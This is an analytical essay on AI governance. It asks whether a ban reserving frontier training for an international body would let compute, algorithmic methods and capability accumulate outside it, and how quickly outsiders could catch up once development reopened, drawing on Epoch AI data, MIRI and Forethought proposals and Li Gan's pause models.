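Capital takes several forms, and a company could redirect some of them to frontier training much faster than others.

Cash is the quickest form of capital, but the largest buyers currently have little to spare. In the year to September 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had about $62 billion left over after investment, 70% less than a year earlier. In the latest quarter, all but Microsoft spent more than their businesses brought in. Epoch AI finds that investment by the five largest buyers, these four and Oracle, has been growing by 70% a year, while cash from their operations has been growing by 23%. According to S&P Global (2026), companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, held cash worth 3.3 times their annual investment in 2021 and have been running it down since. The big technology companies increasingly pay for data centres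 with loans, leases and new shares (FactSet, 2026).

A ban could reverse this within a year. If the four largest buyers halved their planned spending and their revenue held up, they would keep about $365 billion a year that they now invest. They would probably repay debts or return much of it to shareholders, but they could raise money again quickly. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* reports that Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares. A case study of Anthropic, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. When frontier development reopened, companies would be limited by what they could find to buy rather than by money.

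Data centres last longer than the chips inside them. About 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to data centres, whose parts have useful lives of seven to forty years. A data centre finished just before a ban would normally still be standing after a five-year exclusive phase, and Alphabet could fill it with new chips much sooner than it could build another.

Power connections become more valuable as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. A company that replaced its A100s with B200s could roughly triple a site's computing output without using more electricity. Outsiders that kept their sites running for inference would keep these connections and could later use them for training.

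Factory capacity takes the longest to add. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory they use. That memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under growing strain. These companies also make chips for phones, cars and game consoles, so a fall in AI orders would not necessarily close their factories. They could probably return to AI production sooner than anyone could build new plants, if they had kept the specialised equipment.

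Existing contracts would also delay any slump. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including equipment and energy, and had signed another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. The purchases alone are more than four times its planned investment for 2026. Unless Alphabet could cancel these contracts, or a ban voided them, equipment would keep arriving well into an exclusive phase.

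### Waiting for a known opening date

An announced end date would give investors a reason to return before the ban ended, but little reason to buy chips early. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, an investor who waited two years would get 2.2 times as much computing for the same money. Investors would do better to keep their money in assets that are easy to sell, and to spend it first on whatever takes longest to prepare. An outsider might secure land and electricity about two years before opening, build the data centre next, and buy the chips in the last few months.

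Everyone would want chips in the same few months, and factories could not meet that demand. Companies would therefore try to reserve production ahead of time, as Alphabet already does with its long contracts. Some would buy early and use the chips for inference while they waited. A firm opening date would therefore probably move accumulation into the last two years of an exclusive phase without preventing it.

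This reasoning works only if investors have an opening date they trust. According to S&P Global, an investment boom ends when the next project's return no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Uncertainty about the opening lowers the expected return, and each postponement would make investors less willing to prepare for the next date. Neither MAGIC nor Forethought's treaty would give them one they could trust, because MAGIC has no end date and the treaty leaves open whether the project would stay exclusive.

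### A five-year example

Suppose an exclusive phase begins with the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. In the fast case, this stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, close to today's rate. In the slow case, it grows by a factor of only 1.35, the rate at which AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects the chips themselves to improve. Outsiders would then be replacing old chips with better ones while keeping about the same number.

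| Years of ban | Fast case (millions of H100-equivalents) | Added overhang (orders of magnitude) | Slow case (millions of H100-equivalents) | Added overhang (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.40 | 27 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.80 | 36 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 313 | 1.19 | 49 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 781 | 1.59 | 66 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1,953 | 1.99 | 90 | 0.65 |

After five years, hardware alone contributes a factor of nearly 100 to the overhang in the fast case and about 4.5 in the slow case. Outsiders could run training jobs that many times as large as at the start if they used the same share of their chips for the same length of time.

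The fast case is hard to believe under a ban. Even if chips improved by 49% a year, spending would have to rise about thirteenfold in five years. If the four largest buyers alone are spending about $730 billion in 2026, their spending would have to reach nearly $10 trillion a year. Epoch AI doubts that the present pace can last even without a ban unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

The slow case requires no growth in the chip industry. If factories added 13 million H100-equivalents a year, as they did in 2025, and nobody retired any, the stock would reach about 85 million. If all the original chips wore out, it would reach about 65 million, adding half an order of magnitude to the overhang. A known opening date could increase the overhang. Three years of slow growth followed by two years at today's growth rate would add about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although factories that had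 not expanded for three years might not be able to speed up that fast.

These figures leave out several other factors. If an outsider had used half its chips for research before the ban, moving the rest from customers to research would at most double its training compute, adding 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the body took half of the world's chips, outsiders would lose 0.3 orders of magnitude. A limit as low as MAGIC's would also open a gap on the first day, possibly larger than what hardware growth would add in five years.

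### Who would hold the stock

No single actor could use the whole stock of chips, so its distribution matters as much as its size. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led proposal for mid-sized powers to build frontier AI together, estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. These shares come from a sample of computing sites with about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's total for that time, so they could be some way off for the whole stock.

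A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on China's verified systems as a lower bound. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

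Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. If it kept that share in the slow case, it would have about 22 million H100-equivalents after five years, more than the whole world had at the start. A handful of American companies, and the developers that rent from them, would therefore gain the most freedom from opening. If the United States led the body, as Forethought proposes, most of the overhang would belong to companies subject to US law.

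If China kept a tenth of the stock, it would have about 9 million H100-equivalents in the slow case, enough for very large training runs. But it's doubtful that China could keep that share. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. If China stayed outside MAGIC, it would face export controls, and its stock might shrink as its chips wore out. As a member, it could presumably buy more chips.

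A long ban might also spread the stock of chips more evenly across countries. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of inference rises with the number of users in each country, while training is a single concentrated expense that doesn't depend on where users live. If inference became the main reason to buy chips, more countries might build data centres for their own citizens and companies. The largest outsiders would then hold a smaller share of the chips when frontier development opened, but more governments would have enough to attempt a frontier model.

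## Would usable ideas accumulate outside the body?

The two sides also disagree about whether usable ideas would accumulate outside the body. People who expect a large jump assume that outsiders would keep finding better methods during a ban, unless it also banned research, as MIRI's proposal would. They also assume that these methods would still work in much larger models. There is good evidence that discoveries would continue, but it is much less clear how many would work at that scale.

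### How fast methods improve

By most estimates of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and covers *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. This estimate also covers post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

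*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was about 60-fold. One of Alibaba's Qwen models performed better than another from seven and a half months earlier while using about a tenth of the compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year.

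These figures describe catch-up, meaning the fall in the training compute needed to repeat what a developer has already done. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's output. A critic in the comments objected that Scher's results for individual levels ranged from almost no improvement to a factor of over 19,000. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute at inference. Even so, the critic thought a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

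Other recent figures are closer to the low end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a factor of 3.2 a year, based on the falling price of running open models after allowing for better hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

All these estimates rest on thin data because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Ho's 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Outsiders would therefore start an exclusive phase with very unequal knowledge, and the weaker ones could improve greatly just by learning what the stronger ones knew.

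### How much compute a discovery takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, MIRI researcher Peter Barnett investigated how much compute people need to find better methods. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, Barnett added up the calculations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. MAGIC would allow a single training run to use 25,000 times as much.

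Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculations, so researchers could check them without training whole models, though some needed a large cluster for testing. Barnett considered two very tight caps, one set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the other at the speed of eight H100 chips. Even these caps would have left room for about half of the innovations.

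However, among innovations that took a significant amount of training compute, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical one will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. MAGIC would set the same limit, but on each training run, whereas Barnett's figure is the total for a set of experiments. Outsiders could still run many smaller experiments that together used far more.

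The study probably understates what researchers spent, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and often the later work that tested a method in larger models. It also omits post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. But researchers who were short of compute would have used it more carefully, so the caps might have stopped fewer discoveries. More seriously, the study counts innovations without measuring how much each one helped.

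### Gains that appear only at large scale

A few innovations seem to account for most of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total reduction to less than a factor of 100.

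The researchers then trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach modest performance and 29 times as much to reach better performance. They extrapolated that an early form of the transformer would have had about a 350-fold advantage at the scale of 2023. The switch to the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data made up 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the whole period may have brought about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years.

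Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite this work for rates of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. They also give a simple, deliberately extreme model of methods that need scale. Let A be the quality of a developer's methods and T its training compute. The usual assumption is

capability = A × T

In the extreme model, methods are useful only up to the level that the available compute can exploit:

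capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose an outsider starts with A and T both at 1,000, in arbitrary units, giving it a capability of 1 million under either formula. During the ban it makes its methods ten times better, and after frontier development opens it uses ten times as much compute. Both formulas give a final capability of 100 million. Under the usual formula, capability rises tenfold during the ban and tenfold afterwards, while under the extreme one it does not change during the ban and then rises a hundredfold.

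Regulators would underestimate the jump if they judged outsiders' progress by the models outsiders were still allowed to build. Under a fixed limit on training, those models would reflect ordinary improvements but not improvements that need scale, which would take effect only after opening, together with the extra compute.

The example assumes that outsiders could find these methods without large training runs, which is doubtful. An idea that would greatly improve large models can look useless in a small one, so Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to hold back the discovery of such ideas as well as their use. Methods also often look better in small models than they prove to be in large ones. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tests in which better optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training, saved a factor of about 1.4 in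 a model with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 in one with 1.2 billion.

Outsiders might therefore end an exclusive phase with many promising ideas but little knowledge of which ones worked. To find out, they would need large experiments, which they could start only after frontier development opened. But the search might not take long. Forethought points out that a method that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain if someone discovered it later, when more compute was available. Gains that large are hard to miss. For example, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale.

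The evidence that most gains depend on scale is still limited. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach frontier scale. They didn't test post-training or improvements in data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) agrees that the transformer depends on scale, but attributes much of the progress in language models to methods that don't depend on scale, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations.

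Data may matter more than any of these methods, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and training data from 2019 with much newer ones. Taken at face value, their results imply that most of the progress in those years came from data, an interpretation they call naive. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when data and model size are held fixed.

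During an exclusive phase, outsiders could keep improving their data without large training runs. They might have less money for it, though, since leading developers now spend billions of dollars on data because they expect to train better models. Better data also may not always help larger models. Forethought cites evidence that filtering out poor text improves small models but can eventually harm models trained with far more compute.

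### Whether scarcity would produce better methods

A ban might also change what researchers look for. A developer that expects far more compute next year will probably look for ways to use it rather than ways to make better use of what it has. Outsiders under a fixed compute limit could improve their models only by using compute more efficiently. Many of the methods they found would suit only small models. But if a few also worked at large scale, the ban would have led outsiders to discoveries they might not otherwise have made. The jump after opening would then be larger than a forecast based only on chips and the earlier rate of progress.

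Cunningham and colleagues give some support to this idea. Past methods may favour large scale because developers were rapidly scaling up and had no reason to look for other methods. A long shortage of compute might shift research towards small training runs, as it already does to some extent in universities. Barnett also thinks strict caps could encourage methods that need less compute to develop and are more useful for small models.

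One objection is that large developers already have a strong reason to save compute, since a method that doubles efficiency works like doubling their chips. If much better methods were within reach, they should have found some by now. A possible answer is that developers prefer modest improvements that will probably work to radical ideas that will probably fail, while a long ban would leave more time for the radical ideas.

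The available data don't settle whether usable ideas would accumulate outside the body. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of smaller models tended to use compute more efficiently, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a fixed, fairly low score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell by a factor of 50 in about two years, or by nearly 8,000 with smaller developers included. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Developers have learned to make modest models with far less compute, but there is little sign so far that the same skill produces the best models.

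AI systems could do some of the searching, because a ban on training would still let outsiders run existing models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by the evaluation group METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, whose labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, ran out of ideas much more slowly. Outsiders could probably use AI to find the easy improvements early in an exclusive phase, but would then need people or better models to find the rest.

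### What outsiders could learn from the body

The body would know which ideas worked at large scale, which is what outsiders would most need to find out. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small models but not in large ones. If the body published which methods had worked in its largest training runs, outsiders could save months of expensive experiments, and learning which methods had failed would be nearly as useful.

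Departing staff could pass on the same knowledge without publishing anything. They would still have what they had learned while MAGIC's non-compete clauses applied, and if the clauses lapsed at opening, companies could hire them immediately. Some might leave earlier for countries where the rules were hard to enforce. *The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, raises this problem for research restrictions in general, but adds that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

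Access to the body's models would also help outsiders through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. An outsider with paid access to the body's models could similarly train a model on their answers. Distillation does not by itself let a developer surpass the model it copies, so it would mainly help outsiders reach the body's frontier, much like diffusion in Gan's model.

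The body could limit distillation by controlling who uses its models. Scher mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. But tight restrictions would make it harder to share the benefits of the body's work.

If the weights leaked, the body would lose this control. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If the leaked model could automate AI research, outsiders could use it to develop new methods quickly while staying below the limit on training. They would still need large runs to confirm any methods that depended on scale.

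### How better methods weaken a compute limit

Lowering the limit as methods improve would work only for a while. *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. Better ways of training one model across many separate sites would make this happen sooner, since a developer could combine clusters that were each small enough to be legal.

Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

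How soon a limit would become ineffective depends on which estimate of progress is right. The table shows how long it would take for better methods alone to make a run at MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP match a run with today's methods at Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP, which is 1,000 times higher.

| Improvement per year | What the estimate covers | Gain in five years | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
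| 1.5× | Pretraining at small scale | 8× | 17 years |
| 3× | Pretraining | 243× | 6.3 years |
| 10× | All training, Ho's best guess | 100,000× | 3 years |
| 16× | Catch-up, Scher's median | 1 million× | 2.5 years |
| 60× | Catch-up, Scher's weighted average | 780 million× | 1.7 years |

The five-year gains in the last two rows are too large to take seriously. Scher measured a period of about two years in which stronger models kept appearing for followers to learn from, and there is no evidence that gains could continue at that rate for five. The first row may understate outsiders' progress, because it describes models much smaller than 10^24 FLOP would allow. Nobody has measured how fast methods improve when developers must stay at that scale.

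Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a fixed limit would hold for longer than MIRI assumed when it used the figure of 3, and the case for banning research would be weaker. This argument is about how well the limit works while it lasts. When it ended, outsiders could start using methods that had been useless below it.

The earlier example of a two-year exclusive phase also used a rate of 3 a year, so better methods accounted for a factor of 9 in the 54-fold increase in an outsider's effective compute. At 1.5 a year, that factor would be 2.25 and the total increase would be about 14-fold. At 10 a year, the factor would be 100 and the total increase would be 600-fold.

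Outsiders working alone on small models would probably be nearer the low figure. If they could study the body's publications, hire its staff and train on its models' output, the catch-up estimates would be more relevant, at least until they reached the body's frontier. So a body that shared little would slow the growth of ideas outside it.

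## How fast could many actors turn the stock into capability?

Outsiders who have chips and methods on opening day still have to run experiments and train models. Forecasts of how long that would take range from a day to many months, and this is the third point on which people who expect a large jump disagree with people who expect a small one. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much research speeds up with more compute and how much of the work takes the same time regardless of compute.

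### Where the 25-fold and 600-fold figures come from

Tom Davidson's dry tinder essay for Forethought starts from the growth of compute in the Plan A scenario. The world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100 times in total. It grows at the same pace for one more year, then by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year until 2040. Davidson uses the middle of that range and gets another factor of 100 from 2033 to 2040, so the stock in 2040 is 10,000 times as large as in 2030.

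The other input is the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, and a 10,000-fold increase is four:

2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast

2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast

A fivefold gain for each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a research elasticity of about 0.7. At Gan's value of 0.5, each tenfold increase makes research only 3.2 times as fast. This modest change in the elasticity cuts the 2033 speed-up by a factor of 2.5, to 10, and the 2040 speed-up by a factor of more than six, to 100. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take five weeks at the 2033 speed-up or about four days at the 2040 speed-up.

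The 2040 figure is also sensitive to how fast compute grows. The speed-up would be about 240-fold if the world's compute stock grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year in the later 2030s, and about 1,600-fold if it grew by 0.3. These figures are for the whole world's compute, and a single country's speed-up depends on its own share. Under Plan A the American share shrinks and the Chinese share grows, so an explosion in 2040 would be about 350 times as fast as in 2030 for the United States and about 1,200 times as fast for China.

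### Work that more compute cannot hurry

All these figures assume that every part of the research speeds up together. Suppose instead that a fraction f of the work takes a fixed time and compute makes the rest s times as fast. The overall speed-up is then

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

If f is 10%, the result can never exceed 10, however large s becomes. A year-long explosion would still take at least 36 days.

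The table compares these assumptions. Its last row uses the slow case from the earlier five-year example, in which outsiders' hardware grows about 4.5-fold. In the fast case, their hardware grows nearly 100-fold, so the first row applies.

| Growth in compute | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7, 10% of work fixed | Elasticity 0.5, 10% of work fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× (Plan A in 2033) | 25× | 10× | 7.4× | 5.3× |
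| 10,000× (Plan A in 2040) | 625× | 100× | 9.9× | 9.2× |
| 4.5× (slow five-year ban) | 2.9× | 2.1× | 2.4× | 1.9× |

If a tenth of the work is fixed, the hundredfold growth in compute between 2033 and 2040 adds little, and by 2040 the elasticity hardly matters. Even if only 1% were fixed, Davidson's speedup for 2040 would fall from 625 times to 86. The assumptions matter much less in the slow case, because outsiders' research would go only two or three times as fast under any of them.

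Nobody has measured the fixed share, and it might shrink. AI researchers could learn to get the same information from shorter experiments, or do in parallel what people now do in sequence. But some delays come from outside the laboratory, such as waiting to see how customers use a model.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, gives an example of a bottleneck in judgement. In this model, researchers run small experiments, repeat the best ones at large scale, and then find out whether better test scores have produced a more useful system. AI quickly learns to predict which small results will survive at scale, because it gets clear feedback. It learns more slowly whether the tests measure anything useful. If that second kind of judgement improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that outperforms top human experts arrives in June 2027. If it improves by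 only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. The rates are the author's assumptions, but they show how one slow skill could delay developers with plenty of chips by 20 months.

### When catching up adds danger

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published two papers in November 2026 that model AI development through a pause while compute keeps growing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers the advance from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. This advance takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and half of it goes to research on stronger models.

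A developer that starts late can follow the original path with a smaller share of its compute. Gan calls this the *replay identity*:

x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Here x₀ is the usual research share, K is total compute, G is its growth rate, τ is the length of the delay and u is the time since development began. The smaller share on the left exactly offsets the growth of compute during the delay. After a year's delay, compute has quadrupled, so the developer can reproduce its old pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

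A developer that resumes using half of the available compute after a pause would progress faster than before. By Gan's equations, work that would take 18 months without a pause would take 11.2 months after a one-year pause, so the developer would finish only 5.2 months late. After a three-year pause, the same work would take 3.6 months. Outsiders with 4.5 times their old compute would need about 10.8 months if growth then returned to Gan's rate. This assumes they had already reached the starting point, which is unlikely under a low limit on training.

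Gan calls the danger of having a model in use *state hazard* and the danger of training a stronger one *step hazard*, and combines them as follows:

monthly danger = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

In this formula, h is the monthly state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Moving faster lowers the total state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged.

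A pause in which researchers learn nothing about safety lowers the total danger only if the time it saves later removes more state hazard than the waiting adds. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 of cumulative hazard, because the first model is relatively safe, and later avoids 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total because the developer then has a dangerous model. A pause would also raise the total if models were equally dangerous at every level.

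This favours a low limit on outsiders' training, since weak models are safer to hold for years. But the body's stronger models would stay in use throughout the exclusive phase, so the total should also include their state hazard.

Catching up can also add danger if monthly step hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, which Gan identifies as the basis of the worry about overhang. In Gan's scenario, state and step hazard are equal at full speed. Leaving aside the waiting and any safety research, if monthly step hazard rose in proportion to speed, a developer that doubled its speed would halve its total state hazard and leave its total step hazard unchanged, so the combined hazard would fall by a quarter. If monthly step hazard grew with the square of speed, the combined hazard would instead rise by a quarter. It would stay the same if monthly step hazard grew with about the 1.6th power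 of speed.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, which adds a rival, Gan writes the follower's progress as a sum:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, and its coefficient δ is 0.106 in the scenario. On a scale where the whole 18-month course counts as 1, the follower begins 0.058 behind. At that gap, diffusion adds 0.0062 a month to the follower's progress, and the follower's own research adds 0.0014.

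A 24-month pause cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 5.74 because the follower's own research speed would quadruple to 0.0056 a month. Diffusion would start at the same rate as before, since the gap does not change during the pause. The follower's total initial speed would therefore rise by only about half, but the faster research would continue as diffusion faded.

Followers that depend less on diffusion catch up much sooner. All the followers in the table start six months behind the leader.

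| Follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After a 12-month pause | After a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Own research only, keeping pace with the leader | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| Own research only, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

The last row most closely matches the case where a large technology company faces a body that has stopped at a fixed capability and owns no more chips than the company.

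A body that kept advancing would be much harder to catch. Gan shows that a leader keeps its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In the main scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. Because of diminishing returns, the leader needs less than 1% of its compute to advance at that rate. The leader would have to advance at full speed to keep its lead over a rival with equal compute and equally good researchers.

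Overtaking a stopped leader would not guarantee a lasting advantage either. In one scenario, the follower secretly advances from the start of a 36-month pause and passes the leader's frozen position. The leader then restarts and still completes the course first, because the follower, once ahead, has no one to learn from. Similarly, after an exclusive phase, outsiders might reach the body's frontier quickly and then slow down.

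Secrecy would help the body somewhat. Halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months.

None of these figures was measured. The 18-month course, the 75% chance of catastrophe, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the elasticity of 0.5 and the six-month doubling time, and treats the whole scenario as a set of judgements. Some conclusions hold even if those judgements change. For example, a lower overall risk would shrink the effect of a pause without changing whether it helped or harmed. But Davidson also relies on the AI Futures Project, so any agreement between their results is weak evidence.

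### How Anthropic could lose only a few days

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons for delaying training, which were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lifland reported a December 2026 estimate that the delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

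Only some of the other 39 or 40 days are catch-up. Some of that progress is never lost, because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods during the delay. The company loses the rest at first and makes it up later, for instance by using the new methods in the postponed run. The published estimate combines the two.

Gan's equations can be used to roughly separate the effect of catch-up from that of continued research. If a developer stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of the 18-month course, it would finish about 15 days late rather than 42, because it would miss only some of its slowest research and then have more compute at every later stage. If the same held for Anthropic, catch-up would account for most of the difference, and continued research for perhaps 12 or 13 days. The AI Futures Project's model is built differently, so this split is only a guess.

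The estimate also covers only the delay in training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it down more than the training delay.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains how fast companies could catch up after a longer limit. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies agree not to train models below a certain *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Under such a limit, companies would keep discovering methods that they could not fully use. If the limit ended, they could apply those methods and return to something close to the old trend. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour the limit as a way to gain time.

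*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much superintelligence would be delayed if companies had to wait before using each new AI model for research. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Even the 60-day wait adds only about four months because researchers keep working with a slightly older AI model.

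Outsiders under an exclusive body would be affected by both a training delay and a waiting period. In the first weeks, they would be in much the same position as Anthropic. After several years, they would have missed a series of stronger models that could have helped with their research. Paid access to the body's models would remove much of that disadvantage, so a body that sold access might face a faster jump than one that kept its models secret.

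### From opening day to a finished model

The quickest step for an outsider would be to move chips from serving customers to research. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown of an AI company's compute, 64% goes to capability research and 19% to customers. In their slowed-down version, capability research gets 19% and customers get 51%. A company that switched back would have 3.4 times as much research compute without buying any chips. Its research would be about 1.8 times as fast if the elasticity of research speed to compute is 0.5, or 2.4 times as fast if it is 0.7.

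Some inference clusters would need new networking before they could pretrain a very large model. But a lot of capability research is itself inference. Larsen and Dean's category of internal inference includes tests, coding agents and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Outsiders could probably move this work to their inference clusters soon after frontier development opened, and keep the best-connected chips for pretraining.

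The company would also lose revenue from the customers it stopped serving. A large technology company with other businesses could afford that for some months, but a smaller developer that paid for its chips with subscription revenue might not.

By MIRI's figures, a company with a million H100-equivalents would need about a hundred days for a training run of 10^28 FLOP. Practice runs of 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP beforehand would take one day and ten days on the same chips, adding only 11% to the machine time. Studying each model, fixing what went wrong and deciding what to change takes longer. A company that spent a month on this after each practice run would finish the 10^28 FLOP run in about six months.

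Larger runs would probably deliver much of what the developer hoped for. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied this time horizon by a roughly constant factor. The relationship was about the same in both families even though their developers used different methods, which suggests that outsiders could gain from extra compute without the body's exact methods. But experienced teams trained both families at scales they understood, and an outsider that had not trained a frontier model for five years might do worse.

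Experienced staff might be scarcer than chips. If only a few hundred people at today's leading companies are critical, as MIRI estimates, they could fill only a handful of strong teams. The body would have hired some of them, and others would have left the field or gone years without running a large training job. Outsiders that had trained models just below the legal limit would have the best teams. AI agents could help smaller teams by doing much of the programming, but the agents might be weakest at judging which results matter, according to ronbodkin's model.

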